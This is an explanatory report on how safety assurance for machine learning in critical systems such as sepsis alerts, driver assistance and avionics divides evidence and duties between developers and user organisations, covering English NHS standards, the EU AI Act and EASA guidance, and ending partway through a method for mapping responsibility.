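# How safety assurance for machine learning in critical systems divides responsibility between developer and user

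## The parties and the three kinds of safety evidence

Safety assurance for machine learning means using evidence to justify confidence that a system containing a learned model is safe enough for a stated use. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit the data. Engineers now build such models into medical imaging, driver assistance, avionics and mobile robots. Many of these systems are safety-critical, meaning a failure can injure people or damage property or the environment.

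Engineering has a good record with dangerous machines. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, puts the fatality risk of commercial jet aviation in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew every day could expect a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. The methods behind this record depend on someone writing down in advance what each part must do. Nobody has written a complete specification of this kind for a learned model, and the knowledge that could fill the gap is divided between the developer, who knows the model and its data, and the organisation that uses it, which knows the patients, roads or machinery the model will encounter.

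### The parties

Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, supplies hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening disorder in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model scores patients repeatedly and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Epic is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the model or the product containing it and offers it for use (laws and standards also say "provider", "manufacturer" or "applicant"). The hospital is the *user organisation* (elsewhere "deployer" or "adopter"), which puts the system into use and controls the wards, the staffing and the rules for responding to an alert. The physician who sees the alert is the *operator*, the person who works with the system in real time, as a pilot or a safety driver does in other fields.

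A car maker that buys a pedestrian detector and builds it into a vehicle is an *integrator*. It is a user of the model and the developer of the vehicle, and it has to show that the vehicle is safe, often without having seen how the supplier trained the detector. *Regulators*, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, decide what evidence a product needs before it may go on sale. They depend heavily on what the other parties submit.

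These roles overlap, for example, when a clinician must approve a model's recommendation. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the clinician's dilemma. Either the clinician works the case out independently, and the tool adds little, or the clinician takes the advice on trust. The tool and the clinician therefore have to be safe together, but the developer controls only the tool.

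### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Safety engineers reason backwards from harm. A *hazard* is a condition in which an accident can happen. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on software with machine-learning components, gives the example of a delivery robot that moves too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. *Risk* combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. No system has zero risk, so the National Academies, adapting an international guide to safety vocabulary, call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. That level differs between commercial and military service, even for the same aircraft.

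Where a risk is too high, engineers derive a *safety requirement*, a checkable statement of what the system must do or avoid to keep the hazard under control. The work usually ends in a *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. Developers write the safety case, as Habli and colleagues note, but the setting belongs to the user organisation, so part of the argument depends on things the developers cannot control. A *condition of use* is anything the argument assumes that the user organisation must make true. According to *Safety*, reviewers of a safety case may accept the evidence in front of them instead of looking for a hazard nobody listed, and readers can mistake a well-structured argument for a proof.

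### Verification, validation and reliability

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national device regulators, defines *verification* as "confirmation through provision of objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled". It defines *validation* in nearly the same words, except that the evidence must concern "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) quotes both definitions and adds the usual engineers' gloss that verification shows the team built the system right, and validation shows it built the right system. Validation therefore also tests whether the requirements were right.

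In everyday usage, "validation" has a looser meaning. According to *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), medical device rules require validation of the product in clinical use, the software inside it, and the tools that produced that software, including the libraries that trained the model. Machine-learning engineers use the word in another sense, since their "validation set" is data they hold back while tuning a model. A supplier's assurance that a model is "validated" therefore means little unless the supplier states what it was validated against.

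*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs without failure over a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) takes from reliability engineering the idea that a product should perform as intended, without failure and within specified limits. The stated conditions matter most for a learned model. The National Academies describe a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then moved to a hospital that serves veterans or a rural population. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises although the model is unchanged. A reliability figure therefore applies to a model only under a given *operational profile*, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in actual use.

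A model can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, could meet a plausible requirement and still be of little use. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 patient visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, with alerts at the threshold Epic recommends. Within a six-hour window the specificity was 95.3 percent, meaning that about 95 of every 100 patients who did not count as septic triggered no alert. The model would therefore have met a requirement to keep false alarms under 5 percent of such patients. But the alert caught only 14.7 percent of the sepsis cases in that window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Fewer than 4 percent of all visits involved sepsis, so a tool that never gave a warning would have been correct for about 96 percent of visits.

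The second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports median lead times over clinicians of 1.4 to 7.1 hours at four American sites. It also reports an AUROC (the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance) between 0.82 and 0.92. But in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained two AUROCs for this version from the same hospital stays, 0.86 using each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis and 0.62 counting every prediction separately. Whether the model meets a requirement of "at least 0.8" therefore depends on which measure the requirement's writer had in mind. The measure that matters to a ward depends on the purpose of the alert, which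 testing cannot settle.

Reliable parts can also add up to an unsafe system. Ariane 5, a European space launcher, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, explains that its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and still contained a function the new launcher did not need. When that function received an unexpected input value, the guidance computer and its backup, which was processing the same value, both shut down as their designers intended. In most of the five spacecraft losses that Leveson studied, the components met their specifications but the combination failed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that employees can likewise pursue production goals very reliably while compromising safety.

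Most designers of machine-learning products aim for the opposite case, a safe system with an unreliable part. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook, describes a driverless train whose doors rely on a vision model. The model will sometimes miss a passenger, but pressure sensors in the doors stop them from trapping anyone. Platform doors keep people off the track, and fences keep out most obstacles. Control engineers generalize this idea in the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. An unverified, high-performance component runs the system until the system nears the edge of its safe range, and a decision module then hands control to a simpler, verified component. The scheme needs a safe state to fall back to, and there may not be an obvious one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other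 physical systems with learned components, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Traditional safety-critical software follows the V-model. Engineers write requirements, break them down into a design, write code, and then test each level against its requirements, working back up from the code. Jia and colleagues contrast this with how a learned model is developed. The team gathers data, chooses an algorithm, trains the model, checks the result and repeats the process. The model may behave differently after each round, so evidence about the previous version does not automatically carry over.

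A more serious problem is at the top of the V, where requirements are set. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists what is missing: what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must see one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can safely tolerate. Engineers use machine learning because, for most useful tasks, nobody can write down the correct output for every input. In practice, according to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete.

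Conventional software has gaps of this kind too. In Leveson's account, the Mars Polar Lander was most likely lost because its requirements never described a false signal that the leg sensors were known to give as the legs unfolded, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers can at least compare the requirements for conventional software with its code, whereas a large neural network has no line of code that corresponds to "ignore this signal".

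Models can also learn unintended lessons from past practice recorded in their training data. In one project, researchers planned to use a model to select low-risk pneumonia patients for treatment at home. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that asthmatics in the data died of pneumonia less often than other patients because hospitals treated them quickly and aggressively. A model that learned this pattern would have predicted accurately but could have sent home the patients who most needed hospital care. More accuracy on the same records would not have helped, because recognizing the problem required knowing how the hospital treated asthmatics.

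Habli and colleagues find a similar gap in the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London that recommends fluids and drugs for sepsis from 48 items in the patient's record. The record cannot show some kinds of fluid loss, so the system might recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

Learned models also err differently from worn-out hardware, because they fail every time on particular inputs. An axle breaks more or less at random, so a second axle gives real protection. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently misses people in wheelchairs. A second copy of that detector would miss them too, and so might another model trained on the same data. Older safety standards address malfunctions, and these misses would occur without one.

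Verification therefore relies on tests with data, and the tester's data should be separate from the developer's. The National Academies want a separate team that sets its own data requirements, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for more independence the more critical the model is. Even then, some assumptions cannot be tested. A detector for unfamiliar objects can be tested only on objects that somebody has thought of, and the National Academies conclude that it is impossible to check before deployment whether those resemble the unfamiliar objects it will encounter.

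### How published frameworks divide the evidence

Frameworks for machine-learning safety tend not to divide the work into verification, validation and reliability. The closest match is in regulatory practice. According to *Safety*, the FDA requires evidence that a new smart medical device's model is reliable in an offline evaluation, that the entire product is safe and effective in a clinical trial, and that the engineering process meets the state of the art. The offline evaluation concerns reliability, and the trial is validation. Evidence about process only partly overlaps with verification, since a team can follow every step and still produce a model that misses a requirement. The developer can produce the offline results and process records in-house, but a trial needs hospitals and patients.

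Technical surveys mostly cover the developer's work. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) names three requirements for safe algorithms (transparency, formal specification, and formal verification and testing), all of which fall to whoever builds the model. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) sets out seven challenges, such as specifiability and probabilistic assessment, against a ten-step process that ends with operation and maintenance. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) describe the qualities that evidence from each stage of the life cycle should have. They want verification results to be comprehensive, relevant to the context and comprehensible, but find that comprehensibility is still very hard to achieve, which matters a good deal to a hospital that has to act on results it did not produce.

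*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* reaches furthest into operation and describes four layers. The model layer proposes actions, and the system layer carries them out and contains failures. The evidence layer establishes which claims the tests justify, and the deployment layer keeps those claims true through monitoring, intervention and controlled updates. The layers describe functions, not organisations, but they can be roughly assigned: the model layer to the model's developer, the system layer to the integrator, the evidence layer to whoever writes and reviews the safety case, and the deployment layer largely to the user organisation. The survey also warns that parts that each pass verification can form an untrustworthy whole, because one part relies on something another does not provide.

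One kind of safety evidence can support another. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines robustness verification results with an operational profile to reach a reliability claim, which then supports a safety argument. Such combinations are still uncommon. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds that researchers often evaluate components in isolation, and proposes explicit contracts between components.

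Burton shows what a contract of this sort looks like. If *I* is the set of possible inputs and *M* the machine-learning system, then

$$\forall i \in I:\ A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

In words, whenever an input satisfies the assumptions *A* about the surroundings, the output satisfies the guarantees *G*. Nobody can prove this for every input to a realistic system, so Burton asks only that it hold with high enough probability and sorts the supporting evidence into four categories:

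- direct measurement of the failure rate on test samples;
- study of the model's weaknesses, for instance whether errors come in runs, what conditions trigger them and how small a disturbance changes the output;
- operation-time measures that catch errors during use, with the share of hazardous errors they catch;
- design-time measures, such as better training data, a different architecture or a narrower operating domain (the range of conditions in which the system is designed and shown to work).

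No single kind of evidence is normally enough. Engineers can infer little about untested inputs from a measured failure rate unless they also understand how the errors arise. In pedestrian detection, checks on the model's output can filter out scattered false alarms fairly well, but it is harder to recover a pedestrian the model missed. A designer may therefore accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but can justify that choice only by considering the model's weaknesses and the safeguards together.

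Direct measurement is reliability evidence, and the study of weaknesses is mostly verification. Operation-time and design-time measures reduce risk, but someone still has to measure how well they work. The scheme barely covers validation. Burton says that a complete case also needs arguments that the requirements are the right ones and that the assumptions *A* stay true in operation, but covers neither. Yet a developer most needs the user organisation's help with these two arguments. A car maker can assume that cameras are clean, and a software company can assume that a nurse reads each alert, but neither is there to check. The table shows who typically holds the information needed for each kind of evidence.

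| Evidence | Developer | Integrator | User organisation | Operator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Model requirements, training and test data, test results | Requirements for the whole system, links between parts | Local settings, such as an alert threshold | Little | Test records that the developer submits |
| Validation | Intended use, trial results | Effect of model errors on the product | Local patients or routes, staffing, working routines | Whether an output helps at that moment | Trial results that the developer submits |
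| Reliability | Failure rates on test data | Share of model errors that safeguards catch | Operational profile, failures in service | Single errors as they happen | Reports of failures that reach it |

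## What laws and standards require of each party

A hospital knows its own patients and staffing, but it has a duty to use that knowledge only if a law, standard or contract creates one. Three European regimes divide such duties differently. English health care has two matching standards, one for manufacturers and one for the organisations that deploy their products. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) places most duties on the developer and fewer on the user organisation. Aviation regulators assign nearly all the new technical work to the company applying for approval, and leave airlines and air traffic services mostly under existing rules.

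### English health care

The two English standards cover clinical risks from health IT systems, such as electronic patient records and software that supports clinical decisions. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, general practices and social care providers that use the systems. A sepsis model inside a hospital's record system would come under both. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the first versions to 2009 and the current ones to 2018.

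Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must set up a documented process for finding clinical risks and reducing them to an acceptable level. It must keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard with its causes and controls, and write a *clinical safety case report* arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who reviews and signs off the work. DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to take the same steps for its own site, with its own officer, hazard log and report. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) lists workflow changes, user training and links to other systems as examples of local risks.

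The two processes are linked by the *transferred risk control*, a safety measure that the manufacturer relies on but only the deploying organisation can carry out. For example, if the manufacturer of a sepsis alert finds that staff on a busy ward might overlook it, the manufacturer could transfer a control requiring a named nurse to check the alerts at fixed times. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to tell the hospital about this control, and DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess it and put it in place.

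These controls pass from one party to the other in the safety case report. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, requires considerably less disclosure. As Shahidipour explains, the manufacturer must disclose the remaining risks in the instructions, manual or labelling, but need not share its risk file. A hospital that receives only those disclosures learns which risks remain but not why the manufacturer considers them acceptable.

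It is less clear whether manufacturers must send the report unprompted or hospitals must ask for it. Shahidipour writes that manufacturers must send it, but also advises hospitals always to ask. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the report as something that a health organisation can request and should then receive. Under NHS guidance for adopters, the hospital must also make sure that the developer complies with DCB0129, and should not adopt a technology that falls short. A small general practice has the same duty as a large teaching hospital, but far fewer staff to carry it out.

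The standards also exclude some of the most important products. Shahidipour sorts medical device software into three groups, and the standards cover only one of them, software that forms part of a health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker in an electronic prescribing system. They do not cover software embedded in a physical device, such as an insulin pump or X-ray machine, or standalone medical software outside any health IT system. Two models that give the same advice can therefore be subject to different duties, depending on how the supplier packages them. Device law still binds the manufacturer of a product outside the standards, but the hospital has no DCB0160 assessment to complete and no right under DCB0129 to the safety case.

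NHS England calls both standards mandatory, but the law currently requires health and care bodies only to "have regard to" them, not to comply. Parliament has since created powers to set binding information standards, which have applied to these bodies since 7 July 2025 and to IT suppliers since 5 February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers, but the 2018 versions do not. For now, DCB0129 probably affects manufacturers most when they sell to the NHS, because buyers routinely check for compliance.

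Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and industry experts. Every group wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and the groups concluded that no other existing standard could replace the current two. But every group found serious omissions, including the governance of AI, interactions between complex systems, and cooperation across organisations. Participants wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live, and requirements that rise with the level of risk. They judged the current compliance mechanisms insufficient and called for better tracking, clearer consequences and closer links to regulatory inspections. Because the participants work with the standards, their views are good evidence of where the process fails, but they do not measure how often patients are harmed as a result.

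NHS England (2026) then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September, aimed mainly at people who already knew the standards. The next formal step is a report that responds to the consultation, sets out areas of agreement and disagreement, and proposes an approach to the revision. New guidance and templates may arrive before new requirements.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its heaviest safety duties for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as serving as a safety component of critical infrastructure. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by one of the existing laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives transport infrastructure as an example of the first case and robot-assisted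 surgery as an example of the second.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. One change narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component has a safety function if its purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not count. The provider therefore has some influence over how its system is classified, but a component still counts, whatever its stated purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety.

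Under Article 16 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider, or developer, must meet the technical requirements of Articles 8 to 15, run a quality management system, and put the product through a *conformity assessment*, which checks whether it meets those requirements. Article 26, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, lists the duties of the deployer, or user organisation. The table pairs the duties by task.

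| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Run a continuous process to identify and reduce risks (Art. 9) | No general counterpart |
| Data | Use relevant and representative data for training and testing (Art. 10) | Keep input data relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls it (Art. 26(4)) |
| Instructions | Write them (Art. 13) | Follow them (Art. 26(1)) |
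| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it (Art. 14) | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so (Art. 26(2)) |
| Accuracy and robustness | Achieve a suitable level (Art. 15) | No counterpart |
| Proof before use | Technical documentation (Art. 11), conformity assessment (Art. 43), declaration of conformity (Art. 47), CE marking (Art. 48) | No general safety counterpart |
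| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance in use (Art. 72), correct faults (Art. 20) | Monitor on the basis of the instructions, and suspend use if the system may present a risk (Art. 26(5)) |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities (Art. 73) | Inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities (Art. 26(5)) |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging (Art. 12), keep the logs it controls (Art. 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Art. 26(6)) |

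Most of the deployer's duties depend on what the provider has written. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, use them to monitor the system, and carry out the oversight measures the provider describes. Other duties apply whatever the provider has written. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace (Article 26(7)). For Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people, the deployer must also tell those people (Article 26(11)).

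Providers and deployers both have a duty to train their staff, but the 2026 amendment weakened it. Article 4 used to require them to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff. They must now take measures to support its development, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 adds that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26(2) is stricter because the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the "necessary" competence, but it binds only deployers and does not apply yet.

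### How a deployer becomes a provider

A user organisation can take on the provider's whole list, sometimes without intending to. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three acts that have this effect:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently (Article 25(1)(a));
- making a substantial modification to a high-risk system, so that it remains high-risk (Article 25(1)(b));
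- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk (Article 25(1)(c)).

A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A hospital that retrains a purchased imaging model on its own patients' data could therefore become the model's provider. This is a problem because retraining on local data is an obvious remedy when a model performs worse on a new population. A hospital that does not retrain the model keeps its few duties but must accept the poorer performance. The provider can ease the problem by planning for local adjustment in the original assessment, but the hospital cannot do this itself.

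Changes of purpose matter most for general-purpose models. Emergency patient triage is on the Annex III list, so a hospital that sets up a general chat model to triage emergency patients makes it a high-risk system and becomes its provider. The hospital must then draw up technical documentation for a model it did not train.

Under Article 25(2), the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system but must cooperate with the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, this cooperation has explicitly included providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a developer can avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use. A hospital that makes this change anyway has all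 the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them.

Integrators are in a stronger position. A company that buys a vision model and sells it inside a surgical robot under its own name is the provider of the high-risk system (Article 25(3)). The company and its supplier must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give (Article 25(4)). Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendment made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines. However, the duty to reach an agreement falls on both companies, and a small integrator may have little power to make a large supplier sign a useful one. Article 25(5) also protects the supplier's trade secrets.

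### When the AI Act's duties begin

Very little of this division applies yet. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The provider's and deployer's duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which include many medical devices. The revised Article 4 on AI literacy already applies.

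Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the 2026 regulation, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt all later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer that first sells a diagnostic model in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it unchanged, and neither the manufacturer nor the hospitals that buy the model would have the Act's high-risk duties, though existing medical device law would still apply. This gives manufacturers some reason not to improve an ageing model significantly, since doing so would bring in the full set of obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

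The provider's list of duties may also get shorter. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products under that law. The deployer's duties are in Article 26, which is outside that range, so they will remain.

### Aviation

The AI Act has almost no direct effect on aircraft, cars and trains, which fall under Section B of Annex I, and Articles 16 and 26 do not apply to them. For aviation, the 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the technical requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes aviation rules. Those articles describe what a system must be like, so the division of duties between an aircraft maker and an airline still has to come from aviation law.

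The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out how to approve learned models since before the Act became law. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, classifies applications by how much authority people keep:

- At Level 1, the system assists. It gathers and analyses information (1A) or supports a decision, for instance by ranking airports for a diversion (1B), and a person decides what to do.
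- At Level 2, a person and the system work as a team. The system carries out tasks under the person's direction (2A), or the two pursue a shared goal and can pass tasks back and forth (2B).
- At Level 3, the system decides and acts with limited human oversight (3A) or none (3B).

Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. The level and the severity of a possible failure determine how much evidence the applicant, usually the developer or integrator, has to supply.

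The core of that evidence is *learning assurance*, which EASA uses in place of the line-by-line tracing of requirements that is possible with ordinary code. It is meant to show that the applicant has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and handles inputs it was not trained on. EASA draws the steps as a W, adding middle strokes to the usual V-model to cover data and training. The applicant defines the operating domain and the requirements, collects data and checks that they cover that domain, then trains the model and verifies the result. It then converts the model into the form that will run on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, because conversion can change the model's behaviour. Finally, it checks the data and the learning process independently and tests the integrated system against the original requirements.

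The applicant is responsible for all these steps and for the safety assessment. The applicant must also provide explanations, one kind for engineers and investigators and another for the pilot or controller during operation. The operating organisation, such as an airline or air traffic service, must adapt its procedures, risk management and staff training to the new system. The applicant and the operating organisation share responsibility for monitoring. Under Issue 02, the applicant should decide which data the system records for a continuing safety assessment, but the data come from flights that the airline operates.

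EASA has not yet turned this guidance into final rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 and acceptable ways of meeting them. EASA planned a second proposal to connect these to the rules for each branch of aviation. In June 2026 it also proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, so applicants who planned projects around Issue 02 may have to revise their evidence.

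Industry is writing a standard to go with the rules. A joint group from EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American counterpart, began work on it in 2019, and it is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It describes a development process for aviation products that contain machine learning, and its first version concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service. The standard was still a draft when EASA published NPA 2025-07. Without a recognised standard, an applicant has to agree with EASA on what counts as enough evidence for each project.

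### Duties left with nobody or with both parties

The table compares the three regimes as they stood in late 2026.

| | DCB0129 and DCB0160 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Manufacturer | Provider | Applicant |
| User organisation | Deploying organisation | Deployer | Airline, air traffic service or other operating organisation |
| Developer's evidence | Hazard log and clinical safety case report | Technical documentation and conformity assessment | Learning assurance and safety assessment |
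| User organisation's work before use | Its own hazard log and safety case report | Assigning overseers, informing workers | Adapting procedures, risk management and training |
| What passes to the user organisation | Safety case report with transferred risk controls | Instructions for use | Approved limitations and operating procedures |
| Specialist staff | Clinical safety officer on each side | Trained overseers at the deployer | Licensed pilots and controllers |
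| Legal force | "Have regard to", plus checks by buyers | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Proposed specifications, agreement by project |

The largest gap is in testing at the place of use. A hospital in the EU could install a sepsis model in 2029 without testing it on any local records and still comply with Article 26. Article 10 requires the provider's data to reflect the system's intended setting, but no provider can sample every hospital. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights before first use, but it covers only Annex III systems and excludes critical infrastructure. DCB0160 comes closest to requiring local testing because it requires a local risk assessment. Even so, a hospital could assess its workflows and training carefully without measuring how many septic patients the model misses on its wards.

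There may also be nobody responsible for input data. The deployer is responsible for these data only to the extent that it controls them. If an outside laboratory changes the units or timing of its blood results, the hospital may not control the change and the model's provider may not hear of it. Monitoring could catch the resulting errors, but Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor on the basis of the instructions. If the instructions don't specify a measurement to watch or a level at which to act, the hospital can do very little and still comply. The Commission must publish guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It is unclear whether that guidance will also cover the instructions.

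The provider and the deployer share responsibility for human oversight, with the provider designing the means of oversight and the deployer choosing the people who carry it out. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the provider cannot insist on a particular number of staff. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to test whether those people catch the system's errors under their actual workload. The English standards have a similar weakness. A manufacturer can count a control it has transferred to the hospital as a reason why its product is safe, and the hospital can record that it has adopted the control, without anyone checking that the nurse has time to carry it out.

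The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not cover it. By August 2028 new machinery rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These are all duties of the manufacturer. The regulation does not require the new rules to include any of the deployer's duties, so a company that runs a robot with a learned safety component will have to rely on general workplace safety law for its obligations.

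## Naming who is responsible for each safety task

Laws and standards give duties to organisations, but people and teams have to carry them out. Unless an organisation assigns each task, it can have a duty that none of its staff know is theirs. A manufacturer with a duty to reduce risks must decide who checks the training data, who reviews that check, and who can stop a release if the data are poor. A hospital must decide who watches for a model's errors and who can switch it off.

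Project managers usually record who does what in a RACI chart, a grid of tasks against people or teams. Each cell shows whether someone is *responsible* (does the work), *accountable* (answers for its completion), *consulted* (gives advice) or *informed* (hears the result). For the task "prepare the safety case", a chart might make a safety engineer responsible and the head of engineering accountable, with clinicians consulted and the sales team informed.

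Ryan, Porter and colleagues at the University of York, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, find these charts too coarse. The charts cover high-level tasks, but a learned model has a long supply chain of data, software tools and components, and some systems have no end user to put in the grid. The charts are also little help in establishing legal liability after an accident. They record only the plan, so they don't show how one person's late or poor work would affect everyone else. The researchers propose diagrams that trace these effects and that a developer can include in a safety case.

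### Four senses of responsibility

The diagrams are built from statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, set out in detail. An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission, or a consequence such as a collision. "Responsible" has four senses, which the authors adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

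- *Role responsibility* means that the actor has a task, or a moral or legal duty, that comes with its role. A safety driver in a self-driving test car has the task of watching the road.
- *Causal responsibility* means that the actor was a cause of the occurrence, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome.
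- *Legal liability* means that the actor can face punishment or have to pay compensation. For negligence, the actor must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused harm of a kind that the duty covers.
- *Moral responsibility*, in the version that Ryan and colleagues use, means *answerability*: others can reasonably ask the actor to justify what it did.

Porter and colleagues had defined moral responsibility partly in terms of deserved blame. Ryan and colleagues chose answerability instead, because good safety practice depends on a "just culture", in which staff report mistakes and concerns without fear of blame. An engineer who is answerable for a decision may have an excellent justification for it.

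These senses are easy to confuse. Causing harm is normally necessary for liability and moral responsibility, but it is not enough for either. (Employers are an exception, since they can be liable for an employee's negligence without contributing to it.) NHS England has advised its incident investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think investigators can keep the word if they separate the senses.

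An AI system can have tasks and cause harm, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be liable or morally responsible, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. So when a model fails at its task, investigators still have to find the people and institutions responsible.

Porter and colleagues also give four criteria for assigning a task fairly. The task should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. A car maker that expects a driver to take control instantly has set an unachievable task. A manager who tells an engineer to deliver on time, whatever the state of the safety work, has given the engineer conflicting duties.

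### From planned tasks to possible failures

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, an earlier version of the work, give the fullest instructions for drawing a model. The team should include specialists who know the system, such as clinicians, machine-learning engineers, safety experts and lawyers. It proceeds as follows:

1. List the people, institutions and AI systems involved in operating the system, with their tasks and the resources they produce or use, such as patient records and warnings.
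2. Work backwards to the developers, suppliers and regulators whose work those tasks and resources depend on.
3. Record who is responsible for what and in which sense, who uses which resource, and who is subordinate to whom.
4. Draw the result as a diagram of the planned tasks.
5. Go through the tasks and resources with a list of *guidewords*, each of which suggests a type of failure, and draw a second diagram showing where each failure would leave the parties.

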